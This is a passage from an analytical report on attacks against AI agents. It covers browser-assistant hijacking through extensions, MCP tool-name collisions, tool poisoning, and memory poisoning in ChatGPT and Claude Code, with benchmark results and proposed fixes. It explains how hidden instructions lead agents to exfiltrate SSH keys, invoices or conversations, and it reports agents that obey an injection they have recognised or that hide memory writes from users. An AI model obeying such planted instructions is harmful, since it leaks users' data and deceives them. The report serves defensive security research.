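In September, Weizman published BragJack, a set of attacks on Gemini Live in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) summarises the design he found in all five. One part of the assistant runs in the browser, where it can see the screen and take actions. The other runs on the company's servers and directs the first through a single trusted web page, which is on gemini.google.com for Chrome and perplexity.ai for Comet.

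Claude in Chrome assumed that any command from the trusted page came from the vendor. But other extensions can change a page's contents, so Weizman's extension added its own code to the trusted page and sent commands from there. The attacker again needed an extension in the victim's browser, this time with two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change network traffic. The Hacker News describes the attacks as demonstrations, not as something criminals had used.

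The effects of the attacks depended on what each vendor allowed its assistant to do. In Chrome, Weizman could read files on the computer, take screenshots and switch on the camera and microphone, though he could not direct the agent. Comet was the worst case, because he could both direct its agent and read any file. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, he could direct the agent but could not read local files or use the camera. He may have tested the Claude extension before Anthropic introduced its list of nine tasks, so BragJack is not clear evidence that the list failed.

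Google fixed the Chrome flaw (CVE-2026-0628) in early January, in version 143.0.7499.192, two months before Weizman first published that part of the work. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw (CVE-2026-55945) on 2 July, in version 150.0.4078.48. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE numbers and rest on Forever Security's account, although all three vendors paid for the reports, which suggests they considered the findings valid. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, credits only Google and Microsoft with patches.

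Vendors and assessors disagree widely about how serious such flaws are. Microsoft paid $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600 for attacks that, in Forever Security's own comparison, gave the attacker the same power. Google and Perplexity paid $7,000 each. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the Chrome flaw at 8.8, while the Edge flaw, which let an attacker take over the browser's agent, has a score of 4.2. Manifold gave 7.7, well above Edge's 4.2, to a flaw that let an attacker start one of nine tasks, with the user's approval still required. Different assessors scored different products, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Much of the gap probably comes from how far each assessor lowers the score for an attack that begins with a malicious extension.

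### How much the extension could do already

There is a good case for treating this flaw as less serious. Weizman writes that a malicious extension able to read pages and act through the user's logins "is already a serious compromise". An extension with permission to read and change every website can open the user's Gmail and copy the messages without Claude. Claude might save the extension's author some programming, but most of the damage was already possible. ShadowPrompt required only that the victim visit a website, so Anthropic had good reason to treat it as more urgent than the flaws that followed.

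The argument is weaker for an extension that can run only on claude.ai. On its own, that extension could read the user's conversations with Claude but could not access Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub, and ClaudeBleed gave it access to all three. LayerX points out that Chrome's permissions exist to prevent one extension from acquiring another's powers. A user who carefully checked the malicious extension's permissions before installing it would have had no warning that it could reach their email.

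The argument also does not cover powers that no extension should have. The Chrome attack reached the camera and the computer's files, which even an extension with access to every website cannot normally use. The attack through Dispatch went further because Claude Desktop could run programs, possibly on a second computer where the victim had installed no malicious extension. An attacker could therefore get from someone's home browser into an employer's laptop if both used the same Claude account.

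Getting people to install a malicious extension is also easier than it may sound. Microsoft has described an attacker who published extensions that imitated popular AI assistants. Office workers often give such tools wide access to their pages for convenience, and Microsoft saw some agentic browsers download the imitations without the user's explicit approval. Even so, an attacker with a choice will often prefer an email like the one Zenity used, which requires no installation.

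### What Anthropic had repaired by December 2026

The original ShadowPrompt route is closed at both ends. In May, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic also restricted the part of ClaudeBleed that let another extension send Claude any prompt. The weakness in how the extension verifies a user's click was still present in version 1.0.80, the current release in mid-July, and there is no public record of a repair since. Anthropic may have fixed it in a later release without announcing it, as vendors often do, but its status is unknown until someone inspects a newer version. The status of the BragJack flaw in the Claude extension is also unknown.

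Weizman reported the Dispatch flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and aimed to retire the feature by the end of October. On 4 November he wrote that the flaw would remain exploitable until the feature was retired. He added that other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer and rely on the same trust in a logged-in session, but he has not yet published the details.

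A complete repair would have to establish that the user wanted the task. LayerX suggests three changes. The first is for claude.ai to attach a signed token to each message so that the extension can recognise genuine ones. This would do little against a script already running as part of the page, because the page has to be able to produce the token. The second is for the Claude extension to accept messages only from approved extensions and no longer from websites, which would cut off claude.ai itself. The third is to make each approval valid only once, for one specific action. Combined with the side panel, where web pages cannot reach the approval button, this would give the extension much better evidence of what the user wants.

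It would also mean asking the user every time, which "Act without asking" was built to avoid. Malwarebytes advises people to turn that setting off, remove any extension they do not fully trust, and consider disabling Claude in Chrome on computers that handle sensitive mail or business accounts. Turning the setting off restores the approval step, but the user then has to notice when a request in the side panel is not their own.

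## WeKnora, Cursor and MCP: agents that call or believe the wrong tool

The attacks on Claude in Chrome worked because the extension could not identify the sender of a request. An agent can also go wrong on a genuine request if the tool it uses is not what the user or the model takes it to be.

With MCP, the model picks a tool by reading the descriptions that servers supply. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls this design "model-controlled". If a user asks an assistant to check a supplier's bank details, the model outputs the name of a tool whose description fits, along with the details to check. The harness then looks up the name and sends the call to the server that provides the tool.

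Tool confusion occurs when an agent calls the wrong tool, or the right tool under a false or altered description. It comes in three kinds. The harness may match a name to the wrong tool, the model may follow instructions hidden in a tool's description, or a user's approval may stay in force after someone changes what the user approved. An outsider can use any of these to redirect an agent, but each needs a different fix, and published accounts sometimes mix them up.

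### WeKnora: a name that led to another server's tool

WeKnora, from the Chinese company Tencent, is a framework for building assistants that search and interpret documents. Its users can connect several MCP servers, and two servers may offer tools with the same name, such as "search". To tell such tools apart, WeKnora gave each one an internal name by joining the server's name and the tool's name with an underscore. But those names can contain underscores themselves, so different tools could end up with the same internal name. For example, a server called "mail" with a tool called "archive_search" and a server called "mail_archive" with a tool called "search" would both produce "mail_archive_search". In such cases, WeKnora silently kept the tool it had loaded last.

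According to the advisory on GitHub, an attacker who ran an MCP server could use this flaw to replace a tool from another server. When the model called the legitimate tool, the harness would send the request, with any data in it, to the attacker. The attacker's server could also reply with instructions. In the advisory's example, these instructions lead the agent to send its context, including the developer's standing instructions, to an outside address.

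NVD's public record, *CVE-2026-30856 Detail* (2026), dated 7 March, lists version 0.3.0 as the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives a severity of 5.9 (medium). That rating seems fair, because the attacker first had to get the user to connect the malicious server, and the takeover depended on the order in which the user added the two services.

Names can also collide without an attacker. GitLab's copy of the advisory (2026) links to a Cursor forum thread about collisions that made calls fail across services.

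A better model would not prevent a collision, since the model has already asked for the right tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) provides some related evidence from WebMCP, a scheme that lets web pages offer tools to agents. It compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. In two tests that exploited the way WebMCP registers tools, the older models called the malicious tool every time, and the newer ones called it in an average of 94% of runs in one test and 100% in the other. Attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description had much less predictable results. In one such test, Claude Opus never called the malicious tool, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called it in 72% of runs.

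### Descriptions with hidden instructions

The name "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. The company, which sells security software for agents, connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files and pass on their contents as an extra input. When Cursor's agent used the tool, it read a configuration file and the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the keys.

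In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected an agent to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one that offered a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description included a false rule about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had specified another recipient, and it did not need to call the malicious tool first. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that tool descriptions enter the model's context when the harness connects to a server, so the server can influence the model before anyone has approved a call to it.

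Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection that is especially hard for a model to resist. Developers can train a model to be wary of instructions in an email, which is material to work on, but a tool description is meant to guide the model's behaviour. It explains when to use the tool and what to put in each field, and a legitimate description may tell the model to use a different tool for certain jobs.

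Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier among those susceptible, but all its published experiments were on Cursor. More than a year later, on 30 June 2026, Microsoft described how the same attack could work inside a company. In its scenario, a finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio to help with suppliers' invoices. The agent checks bank details through an outside MCP server that the team has approved without a security review. A developer later changes the description of the server's tool, but not its name or the summary that users see. The new description includes an instruction to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to the agent's request. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a plausible answer but also sends the invoice summary to the attacker.

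The finance team is an illustration. Microsoft says such techniques appeared against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026, but it identifies no victim. It also says the attack exploits a trust boundary that outside tools introduce, not a vulnerability in Copilot itself. This slightly understates the product's role. By Microsoft's account, the new description takes effect without review only in configurations where a change triggers no new approval, and the outside server does not control that configuration.

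### How often models obey a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. It used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and 1,348 test cases. In each case, the model received a server's genuine tools alongside a poisoned one, and a user made a harmless request. The study tested 16 models in 20 settings, running four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but it explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks.

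Attacks often worked better against more capable models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those models being better at following instructions. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate against one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 23.7% to 58.5%. The most successful type of attack, which worked 46.7% of the time, changed a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. An approval dialog that shows only the tool's name would not reveal this change.

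The benchmark tests models rather than products. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model requested the harmful call, but they did not run the call, which a real harness might have blocked or checked with the user first. However, they also applied a stricter standard to the attacker by counting a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failed attack.

MCPTox also tested malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places them in a tool's results. When moved into tool descriptions, these instructions succeeded only 0.1% of the time against a model on which MCPTox's own attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. A product could therefore resist the older instructions and still be vulnerable to tool poisoning.

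A newer study, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), ran the tools for real. The two researchers work for Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. In July 2026 they tested 18 models in 12 set-ups against 45 attack scenarios, which made 9,720 combinations. Eleven of the set-ups used a framework (a kit from which developers build a harness) and one used none. The agent made a harmful call in 22.9% of the valid runs. In 255 runs, or about 3%, the researchers confirmed that a planted secret had reached their server. The true rate could be higher, because in many other runs the agent called a dummy tool that recorded the request without sending anything.

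The choice of model affected the attacks' success rate far more than the choice of framework. The rate ranged from 0.4% against Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 framework set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli also found that the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Anthropic's three newest models in the test, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% against two older ones, so more capable models are no longer always easier to fool. Among Mistral's models, the rate rose from 21.6% against Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% against its successor.

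The fall from 36.5% to 22.9% is not evidence of progress over the year, because the studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1, which appears in both, succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the newer study. The very low rates also need some caution, because Shaikh and Montaruli built their scenarios from published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

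### MCPoison: an approval for something that later changed

A software project opened in Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the server on the developer's computer. Cursor asks the developer to approve an entry the first time it appears. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name and did not check whether the command had changed. Someone with write access to a shared project could therefore replace an approved, harmless command with a malicious one. Cursor would run it without asking, and again whenever the developer reopened the project.

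The three researchers work for the security company Check Point, which named the flaw MCPoison. They reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor's release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an extra space, now triggers a new approval request.

MITRE's CVE record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), gives the same cause and fixed version. It lists a severity of 7.2, while Intruder, a site that tracks CVEs, lists 8.8. The scores differ only because they are based on different assumptions about how much access the attacker starts with.

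In MCPoison, Cursor ran the substituted command itself. Tool descriptions played no part, and no model had to be involved. The security company Tenable correctly describes the flaw as "Unverified Configuration Modification". Zealynx's *Cursor IDE MCP CVEs*, a guide from a firm that sells security audits, attributes it to instructions that a malicious server puts into its tool descriptions, and gives the repaired version as 1.2.5. The Check Point report and the CVE record contradict both claims.

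MCPoison is easy to mistake for "tool poisoning" because the names are similar and Invariant Labs had already warned of "rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. In both rug pulls and MCPoison, the approval stays attached to a name while the content behind the name changes. Microsoft's finance scenario combines this weakness with a poisoned description. But confusing MCPoison with tool poisoning leads to the wrong fix, such as Zealynx's recommendation to clean up descriptions before the model reads them, which would not stop Cursor from running a changed command.

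The CVE record files MCPoison under CWE-78, OS command injection, a type meant for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in a command. The label fits the consequence, but Cursor ran the command exactly as it stood in the file, and the fault was in how Cursor remembered approvals. A developer who relied on the label would look for a filtering error, and anyone who grouped flaws by official type would put MCPoison with ordinary command injection and miss its similarity to a rug pull. GitHub issued the records for both MCPoison and WeKnora, and it chose a better type for WeKnora, one for names that resolve to the wrong thing.

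MCPoison required one approval from the developer, but project files in Claude Code and other coding agents have started tools before the user approved anything.

### Remedies and their gaps

Giving every tool a unique identifier would prevent name collisions. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool names should be unique within one server, but not necessarily across servers. The protocol recommends that harnesses tell servers apart, for example by adding a prefix. WeKnora added a prefix, but the combined name was still ambiguous. A server's own name is also unsafe as a prefix because two servers can use the same one. The harness should assign the identifiers itself and reject duplicates instead of letting them overwrite existing entries.

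Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, refuses duplicate tool names. This blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name and helped bring its overall rate down to 16.6%, but it also means that an accidental clash causes an error. Agno, another framework, has a less strict solution. Its *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) announced an optional prefix for each server, which protects only developers who turn it on. Unique names don't protect against false tool descriptions. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the agent called the correct email tool but gave it the wrong recipient.

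An approval can remain in force after the tool's description has changed. To prevent this, Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of each approved description, as do Shaikh and Montaruli. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, so the harness can detect a change and ask for approval again. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), in July 2026 the protocol stopped letting servers vary their tool lists from one connection to the next. This has made comparing lists somewhat simpler, although they can still change over time.

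A matching hash shows only that the text is the same as before. The first version may already have been malicious, and a remote server can start misusing the data it receives without changing its description. Asking for approval again after every edit also creates more prompts, mostly about harmless changes, and users who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. The prompt has to show the full description, and later the full inputs of each call. Otherwise the user will be approving a summary, as in Cursor in 2025.

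Automatic scanning could spare users some of this reading. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 honest descriptions, six of them because they named another tool. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises a more radical proposal, TRUSTDESC, which generates descriptions from the tool's code and ignores what the provider wrote. That would keep the provider's wording out of the context, but it requires access to the code, which users of remote servers seldom have.

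Invariant Labs also recommends stricter separation between servers, and sells software for it. Ideally, text from one server would not affect how the model uses another server's tools. This is difficult while one model reads all the descriptions together, so it is more practical for the harness to control which data may pass between servers. The harness cannot block every transfer, because the finance agent in Microsoft's scenario needs to send a supplier's bank details to an outside service that checks them. Someone has to write a rule that permits the bank details and blocks the thirty unpaid invoices, and probably a similar rule for every other pair of tools that exchange data.

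### Who should supply the remedies

Model Context Protocol (2025) puts most of the responsibility on the products that use the protocol. They must obtain the user's consent before calling any tool, and should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The blogger gkanellopoulos notes in *Tool Metadata Poisoning* that, according to the specification, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Model Context Protocol's current list of security duties for clients includes asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and showing them a tool's inputs, but not asking for new approval when a tool's description changes.

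Developers of the software in between mostly consider this someone else's responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that protection against rug pulls belongs in the product that reviews the tool calls. The developers of LangChain, a popular framework, replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers as they would any outside service, though it promised to explain this more clearly.

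Each of these answers is reasonable on its own. A library like LangChain's has no information about what the user has approved, and an attacker who controls a server the user trusts has already gained a lot. But together the answers leave the defense to whoever deploys the agent. Microsoft's reply is also hard to reconcile with its June article, which advises companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts and review changes to them accordingly.

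The harness is the right place to fix the problems with names and approvals, because it looks up the tools and records what the user approved. Between them, Cursor and Pydantic AI have shown that both fixes are feasible. The protocol could still require these practices, since it now only recommends a way to distinguish names and does not cover renewed approval. SecurityWeek reports that Akamai, a content delivery company, studied the protocol's July revision before its release and concluded that it removes several classes of vulnerability but in places makes security depend heavily on the quality of implementations. Some of the companies that build agent products are also in a position to push for stricter rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both back the Agentic AI Foundation, the consortium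 to which Anthropic donated MCP.

Poisoned descriptions are harder to fix in the protocol. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest a new field that marks text as either a description or an instruction, but a malicious server would fill in that field itself. MCP already has similar labels, such as one that marks a tool as read-only, but they are only hints and may be false (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A harness can hide a suspicious tool from the model or block a call that the description prompted, but it cannot ensure that a model uses an untrusted description only to learn what the tool does.

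## ChatGPT and Claude Code: false entries in an agent's memory

Memory poisoning occurs when outside content enters an agent's lasting memory and affects later sessions. A poisoned tool description stops affecting an agent once the user disconnects the server that supplied it, but if the same text gets into memory, the harness will still load it in later sessions. Researchers demonstrated memory poisoning in ChatGPT in 2024 and in Claude Code in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released fixes that reduced the damage a false entry could do, but neither fix kept false entries out.

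### What agents remember, and when

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. The harness gives an agent memory by storing text and later putting it back into the model's context.

The simplest form of memory is a list of saved facts, which ChatGPT has had since April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT originally added to the list only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Claude Code has a similar feature called auto memory, in which Claude decides what to keep and writes notes to files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every conversation begins with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less. Claude opens the longer notes only when it needs them.

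Instruction files contain standing rules, such as how to test a program before submitting it. The user normally writes these files, though an agent can edit them on request. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md and OpenAI's Codex loads AGENTS.md.

The third form is stored conversation. In April 2025 ChatGPT began using past chats as well as the saved list. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, summarizes what seems useful from many conversations without the user asking. OpenAI began rolling out a much expanded version in 2026. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

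In all three forms, the harness later presents the text as information about the user or the user's wishes. A sentence from a stranger's web page may look just like one the user dictated. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. Automatic memory is more convenient than a list the user has to maintain, but outside content has more chances to enter it.

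### SpAIware: a web page that wrote to ChatGPT's memory

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI in May 2024 that a website could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue and not a security concern. In June, Rehberger sent a demonstration that a false memory could do more than cause wrong answers. The memory in it contained an instruction to send the user's conversations to his server.

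Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack in ChatGPT's macOS app that added false entries to ChatGPT's memory. The attacker didn't need access to the user's account, but had to get the user to have ChatGPT read the attacker's website or document. An indirect prompt injection in that content led ChatGPT to call its own memory tool, which worked as designed and saved the entry.

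ChatGPT then treated the entry the same way as the user's real preferences. The entry was part of every new conversation, so the app kept sending out whatever the user typed and whatever ChatGPT replied, through requests for an invisible image. This continued even if the user closed the original conversation and never visited the malicious page again.

OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247, which blocked the image requests. It had added a similar protection to the web version in December 2023, but the app came out later without it. Rehberger pointed out that even after the fix, a website or document could still write anything into ChatGPT's memory. In *ZombieAgent*, a later attack by the security company Radware, instructions in a file that the user shared with ChatGPT ended up in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering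 each question.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that ChatGPT's memory should have been treated as trusted storage, which third-party data must not be able to alter. The paper lists Embrace The Red among its affiliations, so this is not an independent assessment of Rehberger's finding, but the principle is an old one in computer security. The paper concedes that the principle is hard to apply to agents because the right rule depends on the task. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to read a hotel confirmation and remember the dates wants outside content in its memory. Banning all such writes would make the feature much less useful.

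### MemoryTrap: a package that rewrote Claude Code's memory

Cisco, which sells security products, found a different route into Claude Code's memory and named it MemoryTrap. In Cisco's demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code to set up a project from the internet. Claude finds that some packages are missing and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. One package's installation script runs with the developer's permissions and overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. The script also changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the context before each prompt, and it turns auto memory back on if the developer has switched it off.

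An attacker had to get a malicious package into a project that the victim would install, which is a familiar way of attacking developers, with or without an AI agent. The attacker did not have to persuade Claude to save anything, because the script edited the files directly. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the security organisation OWASP and written by a Cisco researcher who helps run its memory poisoning category, calls the result "persistent prompt injection". That term describes what happened in later sessions, but ordinary malicious software made the edits.

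The entries were powerful because Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of the memory file into the system prompt, which contains the developer's basic instructions to the model. Cisco first planted a harmless rule to start every reply with a set phrase, and Claude followed it every time. The researchers then planted false security advice and asked where to store an API key, which is a password that one program uses to access another. Claude recommended putting the key in a source file that the developer would share with others, and gave no warning.

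A script with the developer's permissions can do plenty of harm without touching Claude's memory, such as stealing the API key. The memory entries mainly gave the attacker persistence, because they would remain after the developer removed the package. Bad advice from a trusted assistant might also end up in a lot of code. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes a poisoned memory that spreads between users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), but Cisco's demonstration shows persistence across sessions and projects on one computer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, memory files stay on the machine and most subagents do not load the main agent's memory.

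Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem, because the entries no longer have the same authority over Claude's core instructions. Scripts could still write to the files, and Anthropic told Cisco that it does not regard this as a flaw. In its view, a script running as the user is as trusted as the user, who is responsible for checking what they install. This is a fair reason for not blocking the writes, since a program can do little to protect its files from other software with the same permissions. It is a less convincing reason for putting the files' contents into the system prompt, and Anthropic's decision to move them suggests that it saw some merit in doing so.

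Text outside the system prompt can still influence an agent. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the files that Claude Code and Codex use as memory. One of these files is CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code delivers as a user message after the system prompt. They tested four models and found that planted instructions could affect both the current session and later ones, although success varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal. The repair to Claude Code therefore probably weakened false entries without making them harmless.

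### What counts as memory poisoning

Ordinary prompt injection and memory poisoning differ mainly in timing. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia says that an injection's effect usually disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a false memory may influence the assistant weeks later, in a conversation that does not involve the attacker. A test confined to one session cannot detect this delayed effect.

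A delay between planting an instruction and its taking effect does not by itself make an attack memory poisoning. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a company's internal handbook, and an office assistant finds the page three months later while answering a question about holidays. The assistant reads the page and acts on it in the same session, without using its memory. If another employee asks the same question the next day, the injection happens again because the assistant retrieves the same page.

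In the handbook example, the attack stops as soon as someone deletes the page. In SpAIware, the user's conversations would have kept leaking even if the attacker had taken down the website the next day. A memory attack differs because outside content enters memory in one session and takes effect in a later one, without the agent having to read the original again.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes poisoned documents in a collection an agent searches. That definition is useful for listing everything that can corrupt an agent's context, but it groups together flaws that need different fixes. The company in the handbook example needs to control who can edit the handbook, while OpenAI needed to control what could write to ChatGPT's memory. The two kinds of flaw are harder to separate in newer products. For example, ChatGPT's memory can now use connected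 email. Looking up an old message to answer a question is retrieval, but if a background process has already added a claim from the message to ChatGPT's memory summary, the claim can remain after the message is deleted.

A rule that the user thinks up and writes in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md is not memory poisoning, even if it is a terrible rule, because no outside content is involved. But developers also copy instruction files from public repositories and forums, as Gadgil and colleagues point out, and a copied file may contain a malicious line. Once the user pastes it in, the line affects every later session, so it fits the definition of memory poisoning. It is still a poor example of a product flaw, because the user made the write deliberately and there was no reason for the harness to block it. A rule against automatic writes would not prevent this, but better review of copied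 files would help.

The definition also excludes an instruction file that comes with a downloaded project and takes effect immediately. In that case, nothing has to carry over between sessions, and the main issue is whether the user has decided to trust the project.

### MemGhost: how often one email is enough

SpAIware and MemoryTrap show that false entries are possible, but not how often such attacks work. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment on personal agents that read email. The researchers, from universities and a research agency in Singapore and the United States, trained a system called MemGhost to write emails that plant false memories. They built 108 cases, using 52 to train the system and the other 56 to test it.

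In each test, the agent found several harmless emails and one malicious one in its inbox. The attacker could send only that one email, received no feedback and did not know which model would read it. In a later session, the user asked an ordinary question that the false memory was relevant to. The cases involved health, money, false information, cybersecurity and disruption to everyday tasks.

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, said nothing to the user that revealed it, and then behaved differently in the later session. They tested two modes. In the foreground mode, the user asked the agent to check the inbox and then saw its reply. In the background mode, the agent checked the inbox on a schedule and contacted the user only if something seemed to need attention.

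The best-known results come from background mode, where the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases (49 of 56) against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% (40 of 56) against an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success rates were lower in the foreground, and much lower when the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done.

| Agent and model | Background | Foreground | Foreground, with a request for an account |
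|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Agent built with the Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Agent built with the Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

The last column is only partly reassuring, because asking for an account mostly made the agent reveal the write and did much less to prevent it. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the Sonnet 4.5 agent did so in 94.6%. The user would have to read the account, notice the entry and delete it. MiniMax-M2.5, one of three cheaper models in the study, saved the false memory in 98.2% of the foreground tests, but the attack succeeded in only 21.4% because the model tended to include its private reasoning in its replies, which accidentally revealed the write. Zhang and colleagues observe that models that show less of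 their work may make attacks harder to notice.

Existing defences did not help much. A detector that examined each email missed about 92% of the malicious ones. Another tool, which reviewed the agent's whole record of actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the agent built with the Claude Code SDK.

By contrast, five simple, handwritten types of injection failed every time against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. This may explain why Gadgil and colleagues concluded that outside content rarely makes Claude Code or Codex overwrite their own memory files. They tried such attacks only in an initial exploration, where the attacks did not easily succeed. Resistance to simple attacks is useful because many attackers will try nothing else, but it doesn't show how an agent will fare against someone who can practise on a copy.

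There are several reasons not to read 87.5% as the chance that a malicious email will work on a real person. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could stop it. The study started with 200 cases and kept the 108 in which a false memory, inserted directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, had the intended effect. This selection removed cases that could not work, but it also made the final stage easier to pass, especially for that combination of agent and model. A small language model judged the results. The study did not follow any memory over weeks of normal use, during which an agent might have revised or dropped it.

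The 71.4% success rate is for Sonnet agents that the researchers built with Anthropic's developer kit, not for Claude Code as Anthropic releases it. They did not test ChatGPT, Claude Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. The last two mostly resisted poisoned tool descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests the same month. Zhang and colleagues said they would inform the developers before publication, but they report no replies or fixes.

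### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer and different in kind. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to add entries promoting themselves to the memory of people's AI assistants. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests ask for a summary of the page and then tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

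Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers promote as a way to make websites more visible in AI answers.

The count is good evidence that people outside research laboratories attempt memory poisoning and that it has become a marketing technique, but it does not show that the attempts worked. Microsoft counted prompts, and does not say how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved an entry, or whether anyone received a biased recommendation. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is invented. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and changed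 over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

The count also does not show how common the practice is. Microsoft does not say how many links it examined, and links in email are only a sample of the buttons on websites, so the 50 prompts could be a small part of the total or most of it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) changed the 50 prompts to more than 50 companies.

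Unlike the emails in the MemGhost study, these links put the company's words in the box where the user types, so the assistant receives them as the user's own request, as with the early Claude extension. The harness can handle this better than the model because it can detect that the text came from a link. It could show the user the request before running it, or avoid saving memories from a prompt the user did not type.

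There is less evidence of criminal use. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk about a campaign that used malicious add-ons for OpenClaw to alter agents' memory files. This campaign is more like MemoryTrap than MemGhost, since the victim had to install something first. None of these sources identifies a real victim of an email like those in the MemGhost experiments, though victims would rarely report an attack designed to go unnoticed.

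### Checking what goes in and getting it out

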